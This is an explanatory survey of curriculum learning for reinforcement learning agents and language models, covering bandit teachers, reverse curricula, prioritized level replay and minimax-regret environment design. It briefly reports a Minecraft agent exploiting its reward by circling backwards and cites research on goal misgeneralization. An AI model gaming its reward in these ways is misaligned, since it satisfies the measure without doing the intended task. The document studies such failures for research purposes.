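A teacher that only moves the walls of a maze can't change the reward for reaching the exit. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) builds this restriction into its formal framework. The teacher sets free parameters that affect how the environment moves from one state to the next, while all levels share one reward function.

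Some newer teachers, such as the one in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), design the tasks together with the levels. In principle, a new task does no harm if the student can see what it requires and the reward measures that correctly, because it is then just another level. But when a language model writes maths problems with their answers, the answers determine the reward. If it gives the answer to 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408, the best policy on that level is to answer 398. If the same question also appears among the target tasks with the correct answer, the student faces two levels that look alike but reward different actions, as with the doors. If the error affects only questions used for practice, a student with unlimited capacity could memorize the wrong answers without harm, but a real network may carry the mistake over to other multiplications. The reward is even less secure if the model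 also writes the program that checks the answers.

### The same best policy, but different results

Even when all three premises hold, they don't determine which policy training reaches. That is also why curricula are useful. For the lock, direct training and the curriculum have the same best policy, but only the curriculum reaches it quickly.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* gives an example in which the best weights depend on the amount of training. The learner faces four situations, some more common than others, and masters each one the first time it meets it. With two training examples, weighting the situations by their real frequencies gives an expected score of 0.575, compared with 0.438 for weighting all four equally. With 20 examples, equal weights do better, scoring 0.997 compared with 0.976. Both sets of weights would eventually lead the learner to master all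 four situations.

The outcome also depends on the student's learning algorithm. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained students on simulated physics tasks with prioritized level replay. These students earned higher returns than students trained with domain randomization, but their networks showed signs of training problems, such as value estimates that ranked outcomes less accurately. On the most complex tasks, the teacher kept prioritizing levels that the students rarely solved. Limiting the size of the network's parameters and changing how it learned values improved results under three kinds of curriculum, without changing the teacher's rules. The experiments don't establish that the curriculum caused the training problems.

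Weights also determine how much each mistake lowers the training score. Suppose a student can easily tell levels A and B apart, and success on either gives a reward of 1. If A makes up 99 per cent of training, a student that always succeeds on A and always fails on B still scores 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may never correct the failure. With equal weights, the same student scores only 0.5. Jiang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for SAMPLR. If the teacher chooses the levels with the highest regret, a student within 0.01 of the best possible score on those levels is within 0.01 of it on every level. In practice, teachers can only estimate regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a student pursues the wrong goal and loses little score by doing so. It assumes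 that the reward remains reliable on the rare levels that would expose this mistake.

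## How does a teacher choose tasks from a student's progress?

The curriculum for the lock worked because its designer knew which levels were easier. An automatic teacher usually has to infer this from the student's scores, which are noisy and change as the student learns. It also has to spend training time on a task to find out whether the task is worth practising.

### Tasks as slot machines

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Here each machine is a task, meaning a group of similar levels, such as all additions of two-digit numbers. To play it, the teacher trains the student on that task for a while. The payout r is the student's new score minus its score the last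 time it practised the same task. The teacher keeps a running average of the payouts, Q, for each task:

new Q = α × r + (1 − α) × old Q

Q estimates learning progress, which is how fast the student's score on a task is changing. In the experiments α was 0.1, so each new reward to the teacher counts for a tenth of the average. In one version, the teacher picks the task with the largest absolute value of Q 90 per cent of the time and a random task otherwise. The random choices let the teacher discover that a task has become learnable.

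Suppose a student is learning to add, and the teacher has these estimates:

| Task | Latest score | Q |
|---|---|---|
| one-digit addition | 0.85 | −0.029 |
| two-digit addition | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| three-digit addition | 0 | 0 |

The teacher picks two-digit addition, and the score rises from 0.60 to 0.61. The reward is 0.01, so the new Q is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.030 = 0.028. One-digit addition now has the largest absolute value of Q, 0.029, because the student has been forgetting it, so the teacher usually picks it next. If the teacher had used Q itself, it would have stayed with two-digit addition.

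Over a whole training run, the teacher's rewards for a task add up to the student's final score on that task minus the initial score. The teacher's total reward therefore measures the student's improvement on all tasks together. Matiisen and colleagues chose this aim because a student may score zero on the final task for a long time, which would give the teacher no information. They assumed that the final task includes the elements of the others.

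Because a change between two scores can be mostly noise, another version of the algorithm fits a straight line through the last ten scores on a task and uses its slope as the teacher's reward. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) still estimates learning progress from such a slope, using up to seven recent success rates.

The first experiment taught a neural network to add numbers of up to nine digits, using correct answers rather than reinforcement learning. The network reached 99 per cent accuracy in fewer steps with teachers that used absolute values than with uniform sampling or the best hand-designed curriculum. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-designed curriculum was hard to beat.

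In the second experiment, the student had to find a target block in the video game Minecraft. The five tasks ranged from a single room to four rooms with walls and lava between them. The student made no progress when trained only on the four-room task, and slow progress when trained on a uniform mix of tasks. The teacher's curriculum did about as well as a carefully tuned manual one. However, it needed an added penalty for moving backwards, because the student could otherwise earn almost as much reward in the first room by moving backwards in circles. Even with the penalty, Matiisen and colleagues had to discard some unsuccessful runs and reported only the successful ones, so the results overstate how reliable the method was.

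### When progress is zero everywhere

*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) illustrates two weaknesses of these teachers with a pair of tasks. Task A takes a long time to learn, and the student can't begin to learn task B until it has made progress on A. At first both scores are zero, so the teacher divides practice equally and wastes half of it on B. If only one of 20 tasks were learnable, it would get 5 per cent of the practice. Later, when the student has almost mastered A, A's score still changes slightly while B's remains at zero, so the teacher keeps choosing A.

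A designer who knows which levels prepare the student for others can give the teacher that information. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses a graph with arrows from easier levels to slightly harder ones. In its mazes, each path starts in an empty room, and each arrow adds one to five blocks, up to a total of 60. The student moves to the next level when its average return reaches a threshold. If its return stays below the threshold for too many visits, the teacher abandons the path and starts another.

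After 20,000 updates, the student solved 99.4 per cent of 1,000 random mazes, compared with 95.0 per cent for uniform sampling. On random terrain for a simulated two-legged walker, it solved 11 per cent of levels instead of 1 per cent. The maze result came entirely from following random paths through the graph. For the walker, a second stage concentrated on levels where the student's estimated regret was high. The method requires someone to specify what makes a level harder, which is simple for blocks in a maze but less simple in domains such as proofs.

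### Moving the start back from the goal

A teacher can also find easier levels by working backwards from a solved task. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the method used earlier for the lock:

1. Start from one state in which the task is complete, such as a key fully inserted in a keyhole.
2. Take random actions from that state for 50 steps at a time, and collect the states that the robot passes through.
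3. Train the student from 200 of these states, together with 100 useful starting states from earlier rounds to limit forgetting.
4. Keep the starting states from which the student succeeded between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and take random actions from those to find new ones.

The random actions ensure that every starting state is physically possible. Changing the angles of a robot arm's joints directly would often put the arm inside another object.

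In one test, a simulated arm had to fit a ring over a peg. In another, it had to insert a key, turn it, push it forward and turn it back. Students trained from uniformly chosen starting states succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with the ring and 2 per cent with the key, and only from positions very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, they succeeded from a wide range of distant positions. Expanding from all previous starting states, without the 10–90 per cent rule, also beat uniform sampling but was slower.

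Salimans and Chen needed a recording of a whole successful game, whereas this method needs only one goal state. But it still requires a simulator that can start the robot in any state. It also requires actions that can be undone, because it finds starting states by taking random actions from the goal, and random actions won't turn an omelette back into whole eggs.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, train language models with a reverse curriculum that needs no preset schedule. Their method restarts the model from partial solutions, choosing each in proportion to how often the model reaches it, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards that follow. Once the model reliably finishes from a late point, that standard deviation falls and practice can move to earlier points. The method beat GRPO on most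 of the paper's maths and game benchmarks while generating fewer tokens per update.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

When a student must reach many different places, the teacher can keep the starting position fixed and vary the goal. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues again look for tasks with success rates between 10 and 90 per cent. They train one network to recognise goals in this range and another to propose goals that the first accepts. A third of the practice goals come from earlier rounds.

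The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, which earned a reward of 1 for getting close to its goal and nothing otherwise. The proposed goals moved through the maze as the robot improved. Only about 20 per cent of them fell within the intended range, but the robot still learned much faster than with uniformly chosen goals. It did almost as well as with a far less efficient method that tested random goals and kept only those in the range. Any lower limit below 25 per cent and any upper limit above 75 per cent gave basically the same result.

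The robot didn't solve the maze when its reward was replaced with a penalty for distance from the goal. It learned to stand still, because moving led to larger penalties. The same penalty worked perfectly in another test where the best route was a straight line.

### One agent sets a task for another

Some proposed goals are impossible, such as reaching a point inside a wall. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017) avoids this by having the teacher, Alice, carry out each task before the student, Bob, attempts it. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob then has to reach the same final state from the same start or, in another version, return from Alice's final state to the start. The first type of task is always possible because Alice has just done it, but the second is possible only if her actions can be undone.

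The reward for Alice, the teacher, is proportional to how many more steps Bob, the student, needs to complete a task than she does. If Alice needs 10 steps and Bob needs 30, her reward is proportional to the 20 extra steps. Alice therefore has an incentive to find tasks that she can demonstrate quickly but Bob can't yet do quickly. Unlike a visit-count bonus, this reward can lead Alice to send Bob back to a familiar state that is still hard to reach.

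In the robot maze with varying goals, this method beat uniform sampling but did worse than the goal-generating network. The comparison did not count Alice's practice episodes, which were about as numerous as Bob's. Florensa and colleagues found that the method performed very poorly in a simpler maze with varying starting states, because Alice often got stuck proposing unhelpful starts. Like Bob, Alice is a reinforcement learner and can fail to explore.

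### Learning progress without a list of tasks

Matiisen and colleagues' teacher needs a fixed list of tasks. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, applied the same idea to obstacle courses whose height and spacing could take any value. Since the student almost never sees the same course twice, the teacher compares each result with the most similar earlier course:

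absolute learning progress = |new return − return on the nearest earlier course|

In the method ALP-GMM, the teacher chooses tasks by absolute learning progress, which is the size of the difference between the student's return on a course and its return on the nearest earlier course. If a course with obstacles of height 1.2 gives a return of 80, and the nearest earlier course gave 30, the absolute learning progress is 50. The teacher periodically fits a Gaussian mixture model to the last 250 courses, which groups them into between 2 and 10 overlapping clusters by their parameters and progress. It chooses one new course in five at random. For the others, it picks a cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's average progress and draws a course from it.

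Most of the courses were impossible for a walker with short legs. After 20 million steps, ALP-GMM's student had mastered 14.9 per cent of the test courses, significantly more than a student trained on random courses. A student trained on a hand-designed curriculum that started with the easiest courses mastered more than 20 per cent. With the standard walker, the hand-designed curriculum led for the first 10 million steps, but its student then got worse and ALP-GMM finished ahead. The hand-designed curriculum moved gradually towards harder courses, so its student may have forgotten the earlier ones.

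### Learnability

Measuring progress requires scores from at least two points in time. A simpler measure uses only the student's current success rate p on a level. *No Regrets* (2024) defines learnability as p(1 − p) and interprets it as the chance of a useful success multiplied by the room for improvement.

Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive this from a simple case. A student chooses between two buttons. The good button wins with probability p\*, and the other never wins. If the student presses the good button with probability q, its success rate is p = q × p\*. It learns by a basic policy gradient with no baseline, so a failed episode changes nothing. A success moves the student towards the good button by an amount proportional to 1 − q, because a press that is already almost certain can't become much more likely.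 The expected improvement is therefore

2η × p × (1 − p/p\*)

where η is the learning rate. If the good button always wins, p\* is 1 and the improvement is proportional to p(1 − p).

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Average absolute advantage in GRPO | Chance that eight attempts all fail or all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8% |
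| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The third column is 2√(p(1 − p)), which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) derive in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*. It ranks levels in the same order as learnability but falls less steeply towards the extremes.

The derivation assumes that practice on one level doesn't affect the student's performance on any other. Learnability therefore measures how much the student is likely to gain on that level. It leaves out the main benefit of a curriculum, which is that easy levels prepare the student for hard ones.

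### The coin flip

Suppose the student must predict a fair coin flip in one level. There is nothing to learn, but the success rate stays at 0.5, so the level's learnability is 0.25, the highest possible value. A teacher that always picks the highest learnability could keep choosing this level forever, just as a curious student can watch a noisy television forever. The full formula avoids this problem because p and p\* are both 0.5, which makes the expected improvement zero. But a teacher seldom knows p\*. Florensa and colleagues assume that if a goal is reachable, some policy reaches it reliably. Portelas and colleagues object that intermediate difficulty doesn't guarantee progress, so a teacher can get stuck on goals that the student will never master.

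True learning progress on the coin flip is zero, but random rewards can make the estimate nonzero. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0, two independent guesses get different rewards half the time, so ALP-GMM's measure would average 0.5. For any constant success rate p, it averages 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability. The problem is smaller when returns depend mainly on skill, as they do for a walker on an obstacle course.

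Matiisen and colleagues' teacher averages the changes in score before it takes the absolute value, so rises and falls mostly cancel. With α = 0.1 and each score based on one guess, the absolute value of Q for the coin flip stays around 0.05. A student that goes from never succeeding to always succeeding over 100 visits improves by only 0.01 per visit, so the teacher needs to average each score over many episodes to tell that progress from noise. This leaves less time for other tasks.

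### Choosing problems for language models

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all attempts at it get the same reward. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how often this happens with a small Qwen model and 37,970 maths problems. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34.3 per cent of the problems and solved all eight on 17.1 per cent. During training on uniformly chosen problems, raising the number of attempts per problem from 4 to 32 only halved the share of problems whose attempts all got the same reward, from 62 to 31 per cent.

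Before training, developers can remove problems that the model always solves or always fails, but the model may later learn to solve some of the ones it failed. A method called DAPO instead filters during training. It generates several attempts at each problem, discards them if they all get the same reward, and continues until the batch is full. This adjusts the selection as the model's abilities change, but wastes the computation used to generate the discarded attempts.

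A bandit algorithm can predict which problems will be useful before the model attempts them. Chen and colleagues' Self-Evolving Curriculum uses Matiisen and colleagues' update rule, with each difficulty level as an arm of the bandit. The bandit's reward is the average absolute advantage, so it favours problems that the model solves about half the time, whether or not the model is improving on them. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) keeps a reward based on progress, which is the model's current accuracy minus its moving average.

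Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on three kinds of puzzle and on competition maths. In Countdown, the model combines numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it deduces who owns what from clues, and in ARC-1D, it infers a rule from examples. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The puzzle tests are harder than anything in training, and AIME is a difficult maths exam.

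| Test | Model size (parameters) | Random order | Easy to hard | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 3 billion | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Zebra | 3 billion | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 |
| ARC-1D | 3 billion | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 3 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Countdown | 7 billion | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra | 7 billion | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D | 7 billion | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
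| AIME 2024 | 7 billion | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

The bandit helped the smaller model on every test in the table. With the larger model, random order did slightly better than the bandit on Countdown and ARC-1D. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already learn from harder problems, so it needs less guidance. The AIME gains are weak evidence because the exam has only 30 problems, and the smaller model's gain of 2.5 percentage points is less than one problem. A fixed order from easy to hard did worse than random order in five of the eight rows, probably because it kept the model on easy problems for too long.

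When a program generates the problems, the teacher can adjust their difficulty directly. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such generators, each with a program that checks the answers. In its curriculum test, a model learned to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70 per cent over 20 training steps. It learned faster than a model that practised on all lengths equally, and ended up better even on the longest words. The test covered a single task with an obvious measure of difficulty, which favours a curriculum.

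### How much does a better choice of problems help?

In Koyluoglu's experiments with language models, the teacher sorts problems into nine groups by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each group, it estimates how much rewards currently vary between attempts at the same problem, and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. To choose a problem, it draws a random value for each group based on the estimate and its uncertainty, then picks from the group with the highest value, a method called Thompson sampling. The estimates become more uncertain for groups it hasn't tried recently, so it occasionally draws a high value for one of them and tries that group again.

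Koyluoglu compared the curriculum with uniform sampling across ten ways of dividing a batch between problems and attempts. The learning rate was tuned separately for both methods in each case, which took 168 training runs in total. The untrained model answered 37.5 per cent of the test problems correctly. The best result was 41.6 per cent with uniform sampling and 42.9 per cent with the curriculum. The curriculum scored higher in seven of the ten cases, and its average lead across all ten was 0.64 percentage points. The three cases where it scored lower all used only four problems per training step.

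When both methods used the same learning rate, the average gain was 0.26 points at one rate and 1.31 points at twice that rate. A comparison at a single learning rate can therefore make a curriculum look much better or worse than it is.

For one batch setting, Koyluoglu also compared several ways of choosing problems:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Attempts per training step |
|---|---|---|
| uniform sampling | 40.2 | 64 |
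| removing always-failed and always-solved problems once | 41.2 | 64 |
| fixed weights that favour harder problems the model can sometimes solve | 41.6 | 64 |
| adaptive curriculum | 42.3 | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5 | 137 |

Choosing problems once, before training, gave half to two thirds of the adaptive teacher's gain. Across the ten batch settings, the gain in accuracy had no correlation with the share of problems producing no gradient that the teacher removed, even though avoiding such problems is the usual explanation for these gains. Variety of difficulty within a training step predicted the gain much better, but increasing that variety directly helped less than the correlation suggested.

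*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) found little benefit from ordering in a different setting, where language models learned to write designs for neural networks. Random order matched or exceeded the curriculum's best score at most stages, but it was less stable, and in one epoch none of its 15 designs worked. The experiment tried only one random order, so it can't show how much results vary between orders.

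Language models gained little from the curriculum, whereas students in the key and Minecraft tasks made little or no progress without easier levels. Uniform sampling from Koyluoglu's maths problems already provides many that the model sometimes solves, and the curriculum mainly made the model more consistent on these. With the curriculum, the model solved 15.1 per cent of test problems in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2 per cent with uniform sampling. It solved 75.0 per cent at least once, compared with 75.5 per cent. When the model never solves a problem, a teacher can help only if other levels teach the missing skills, and a fixed list of problems may not include such levels.

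## How does prioritized level replay work?

The teachers described so far choose among groups of similar tasks or adjust a parameter such as the height of an obstacle. Many games used in research allow neither, because a program generates each level from a seed, a number that fixes all the program's random choices. The same seed always produces the same level, but the number doesn't indicate the level's difficulty, and neighbouring seeds can produce completely different levels, so a teacher can return to a level by reusing its seed but can't design one.

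*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) presents a teacher for this setting. The teacher scores a level from a single episode, using the errors in the student's predictions of the return. The aim is for the student to also do well on levels it has never seen.

### The algorithm

1. Before each episode, the teacher decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. In the main experiments, the chance of a replay equalled the share of training levels already played, so it was 25 per cent after 50 of 200 levels.
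2. For a replay, the teacher draws a level using probabilities based on scores and on how long ago the student last played each level.
3. The student plays one episode.
4. The teacher gives the level a new score and records the episode number.
5. The student trains on a batch of such episodes in the usual way.

The score uses the student's value function V, which predicts the return from each state. At step t, the prediction error is

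δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward and γ the discount factor. The error is positive when a step turns out better than predicted. The level's score averages accumulated errors over the T steps of the episode:

S = (1/T) × Σ_t |Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} × δ_k|

The number λ, 0.95 in the experiments, sets how much later errors count. The inner sum is an estimate of the advantage that the student's learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), already computes, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

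If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the actual return from step t minus the predicted return. Suppose an episode has three steps and ends with a reward of 1, and the student predicted returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The errors are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which average to a score of 0.4.

The teacher then ranks the levels from the highest score to the lowest and combines two probabilities:

P_score(i) = (1/rank_i)^{1/β} / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^{1/β}

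P_stale(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(i) + ρ × P_stale(i)

Here c is the current episode number, C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i, and ρ is the share of replays that depends on staleness. A smaller β concentrates practice on the top-ranked levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this mixture to choose which levels to replay.

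Suppose the teacher has four stored levels at episode 100, with ρ = 0.1:

| Level | Score | Last played | P_score (β = 1) | P_stale | P_replay (β = 1) | P_replay (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sometimes solved | 0.40 | 98 | 48% | 2% | 43.4% | 90.1% |
| B, usually solved | 0.15 | 90 | 24% | 10% | 22.6% | 1.1% |
| C, always solved | 0.05 | 70 | 16% | 30% | 17.4% | 3.0% |
| D, never solved | 0.01 | 42 | 12% | 58% | 16.6% | 5.8% |

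Jiang and colleagues got their best results on video games with β = 0.1. At that setting, the second-ranked level has only 1/1,024 of the top level's weight, so the teacher picks A about nine times in ten. If the student then plays A and A's score falls to 0.10, B becomes the top-ranked level and its probability rises to about 91 per cent.

The staleness term matters because scores go out of date. Without it, the teacher would choose D about once in a million replays, even if practice on other levels had since made D solvable. In the experiments, using only scores or only staleness did considerably worse than choosing levels uniformly.

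### Why a prediction error can indicate learning potential

When a student always fails or always succeeds on a level, it learns to predict that outcome, and its error is close to zero. Errors are larger on levels that it solves only sometimes. If success earns 1 point and has probability p, an accurate prediction at the start is p. The error is then 1 − p after a success and p after a failure, which averages 2p(1 − p), or twice the learnability.

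Jiang and colleagues give a further reason, which they call the value correction hypothesis. While the student is improving on a level, its predictions lag behind its results, which raises the error. But the effect can be small. If the success rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 and the student still predicts 0.2, the average error is 0.56, compared with 0.48 for an accurate prediction. Most of the score reflects how uncertain the outcome is rather than how fast the student is improving.

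### Results on 16 video games

Procgen is a set of 16 games that generate levels from seeds. Jiang and colleagues trained students on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, with ten training runs per game, and tested them on unseen levels. They compared their teacher with uniform sampling, with a version of Matiisen and colleagues' learning-progress teacher, and with two data-augmentation methods, which train the student on altered observations.

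| Method | Average test return (uniform sampling = 100) |
|---|---|
| learning-progress teacher | 103 |
| mixreg (data augmentation) | 114 |
| prioritized level replay | 128 |
| UCB-DrAC (data augmentation) | 130 |
| UCB-DrAC with prioritized level replay | 176 |

Prioritized level replay brought statistically significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. The average gain was 28 per cent, but it would be 17 per cent without BigFish, where the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9. The median gain across all 16 games was about 9 per cent. In a harder version with 500 training levels, the average gain was 35 per cent.

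Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, wrote their own implementation of prioritized level replay and reproduced the results almost exactly on ten of the games. In their comparison, prioritized level replay was the only curriculum that beat random levels on Procgen. A teacher based on learning progress did worse than random levels, and one based on learnability did about the same as random levels.

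### Why do students do better on new levels?

A student with only 200 training levels can memorize them. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) tested how well a simple classifier could identify the current level from the student network's internal features. The classifier was right 49 per cent of the time for students trained on uniformly chosen levels and 35 per cent for students trained on levels prioritized by prediction error. Random guessing would be right 0.5 per cent of the time.

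Garcin and colleagues argue that a network can predict the return on every training level perfectly only if it recognizes each level. A very low error can therefore be a sign of memorization, and the teacher rarely replays levels with low errors. But avoiding memorization isn't enough to get high test returns. When the researchers directly prioritized the levels that were hardest for a classifier to identify, its accuracy fell to 19 per cent and the gap between training and test returns was the smallest of all. Test returns were also the lowest, because the students learned less in training.

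In *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay*, Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues (2021) suggest a more mechanical explanation. PPO multiplies each update by the same advantage estimate that the teacher uses to score levels. The teacher therefore favours levels that cause large changes to the network, which may speed up learning and improve results on new levels.

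### An order from easy to hard

Procgen levels have no difficulty labels, so Jiang and colleagues looked for a curriculum in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In one environment, the student crosses between one and four rooms to reach a goal. In another, it finds a key, unlocks a door and picks up an object. In its harder levels, the key is under a box or a ball blocks the door. The teacher received only level seeds, but the researchers could sort the levels by difficulty afterwards.

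In the plotted runs, the teacher's probabilities gradually moved from easier to harder levels, although nobody had programmed that order. With prioritized level replay, the average test return on the obstructed mazes rose from 0.53 to 0.85 in the easier version and from 0.65 to 0.73 in the harder one. In the room-crossing environment, the student learned faster, but its final return barely changed (0.81 instead of 0.80). Each average comes from only three or four training runs.

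The harder mazes also show that the teacher can't order levels usefully until the student has had some successes. It found no useful order for about the first 4,000 updates. After that, the curriculum worked well enough that a student with 6,000 training levels beat one trained on levels sampled uniformly from the full set of about 4 billion.

An easy start may provide much of the benefit by itself. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots to walk on rough terrain. One method they tested was Robust PLR, a later variant that trains the student only on replayed levels with high estimated regret. On mild random terrain, it beat uniform sampling on four of the five robots. A fixed distribution of easy levels, with every feature shrunk to a tenth of its size, did even better on the same four. For the Unitree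 Go1 robot, the success rates were 34.9 per cent with uniform sampling, 45.9 per cent with Robust PLR and 61.6 per cent with easy levels. But the mild test terrain favours easy training levels. On terrain types that no method had trained on, such as regular stairs and trenches, Robust PLR and the easy levels were nearly equal on three robots, and Robust PLR was ahead on the other two.

### When a seed reveals little

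Replaying a seed helps only if the seed determines what the student will face. Sullivan and colleagues found that prioritized level replay did no better than random levels in NetHack, a dungeon game in which two episodes from the same seed can diverge within a few steps. The score from one episode is then a poor predictor of the next. They also found no benefit in Neural MMO, a game with 128 agents, where the other agents may affect difficulty more than the map does.

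Prioritized level replay helped in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. The teacher chose among tasks instead of seeds, and about 90 per cent of the tasks were impossible. Students learned almost nothing from random tasks but improved slowly with prioritized level replay, because impossible tasks soon produce small prediction errors and the teacher then picks them less often. Teachers that used success rates did better, probably because Crafter reports directly whether the student completed each task.

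### Random rewards and hidden goals

Random rewards cause the same problem here as the coin flip and the noisy television did earlier. If a level ends with a reward of either 0 or 10, chosen at random, the best prediction is 5, which is wrong by 5 every time. If other levels have lower scores, the teacher keeps ranking this one first and picks it for about 90 per cent of replays at β = 0.1. Doubling the rewards would double the score without making the level any more useful.

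Prediction errors can also persist when the rewards aren't random. Korshunova and colleagues describe a student in the middle of a long corridor with a goal hidden at one end. Its best strategy is to check one end and then, if necessary, the other. Discounting makes the goal worth more if it is at the first end the student checks. The student can only predict an average of the two values, so its prediction is wrong either way, even though it has nothing left to learn.

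Their alternative is return dispersion, which scores a level by how much the student's return varies between episodes. In the corridor, a perfect student always collects the same undiscounted reward, so the score is zero. They tried two measures, each based on 12 extra episodes per level:

- The standard deviation is highest when the student solves a level half the time. It is 0.50 for 6 successes in 12 and 0.28 for 1 in 12, if success earns 1 point.
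- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average return. It favours rarely solved levels, with a value of 1.0 for 6 successes and 3.3 for a single success.

Across all 16 Procgen games, neither measure did better than prediction errors, but in the six games that give a single reward for finishing a level, at least one of the two did as well or better. In CaveFlyer, the student can also collect points by destroying objects, so its returns vary for reasons unrelated to whether it can finish. In Plunder, the coefficient of variation did particularly badly, possibly because it selected levels that were too hard from the start.

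Choosing the better measure for each game after seeing the results gave a marked improvement, but a designer would need to know in advance which one to use. The comparison also favours return dispersion by not counting the 12 extra episodes as training time. Random rewards remain a problem because they also make returns vary.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses random rewards in a related method, which replays individual steps from the student's past instead of whole levels. The researchers train several value networks to measure the uncertainty that more learning could remove, then divide it by an estimate of the noise that learning can't remove. On a set of Atari games, this worked better than prioritizing by prediction error. Applying it to levels would mean training several value networks instead of one.

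### When the student's predictions deteriorate

The teacher relies on the student's value function to choose levels, so a problem in the student's network can also lead to poor choices. The training problems that Obando-Ceron and colleagues found, described earlier, arose in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics puzzles. Their small puzzles had up to 7 shapes and 1 joint, and their large ones had up to 16 shapes and 6 joints. Each student trained for 2 billion steps.

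In the experiments, the value estimates were less accurate, the network's parameters grew, and its internal features became less varied. All three problems were worst on the large puzzles, where the teacher kept prioritizing levels that the students rarely solved.

The researchers used weight clipping to keep every parameter of the value function within a fixed range after each update. They also trained the student's value function with HL-Gauss, which makes the network predict probabilities for 51 possible values instead of a single number. This limits how much one very wrong prediction can change the output layer. Clipping accounted for most of the gain on the large puzzles. When training on small puzzles continued to 5 billion steps, the ordinary student's return declined, while the stabilized student kept improving.

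The moving task distribution is probably not the only cause, because the same remedies also helped students trained with domain randomization, where the task distribution never changes. Even then, the student encounters different situations as its policy changes. How abruptly the tasks change may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks largely keep their ability to learn when tasks change gradually, whereas earlier studies found losses after abrupt changes.

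Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested an abrupt change by training students on small puzzles, then medium ones, then small ones again. After the return to small puzzles, the ordinary student lost much of what it had gained on medium puzzles, while the stabilized student kept more of it. Both used the same replay rule and kept their stored levels throughout, so the difference came from the student's network, not extra review.

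## What does unsupervised environment design guarantee?

Prioritized level replay often improves results on new levels, but it puts no limit on how badly the student may do on any one of them. Dennis and colleagues proved such a limit by treating the choice of levels, a problem they named unsupervised environment design, as a game between student and teacher. The limit holds only at an equilibrium of the game, which training may never reach.

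### Three ways to fill in an environment

The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as a grid where the walls, the start and the goal can go anywhere. Each setting of the parameters gives one level. The student's actions and the reward for reaching the goal stay the same across levels. The parameters can also vary from step to step, for instance if they are forces that push on a robot's joints. A teacher is a rule that assigns a probability to each setting based on the current student.

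Dennis and colleagues compare three such rules. Each matches a classical principle for decisions under ignorance, where someone can list the possible situations but can't say how likely they are:

- Domain randomization draws the parameters at random, whatever the student can do. This is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason.
- A worst-case teacher picks the level where the student's return is lowest. It corresponds to Wald's maximin rule.
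- A regret teacher picks the level where the student's regret is highest, which corresponds to Savage's minimax regret.

Against a regret teacher, the student does best with a policy that makes its largest regret as small as possible:

minimax regret policy = the π that minimizes max over ℓ of [V\*(ℓ) − V(π, ℓ)]

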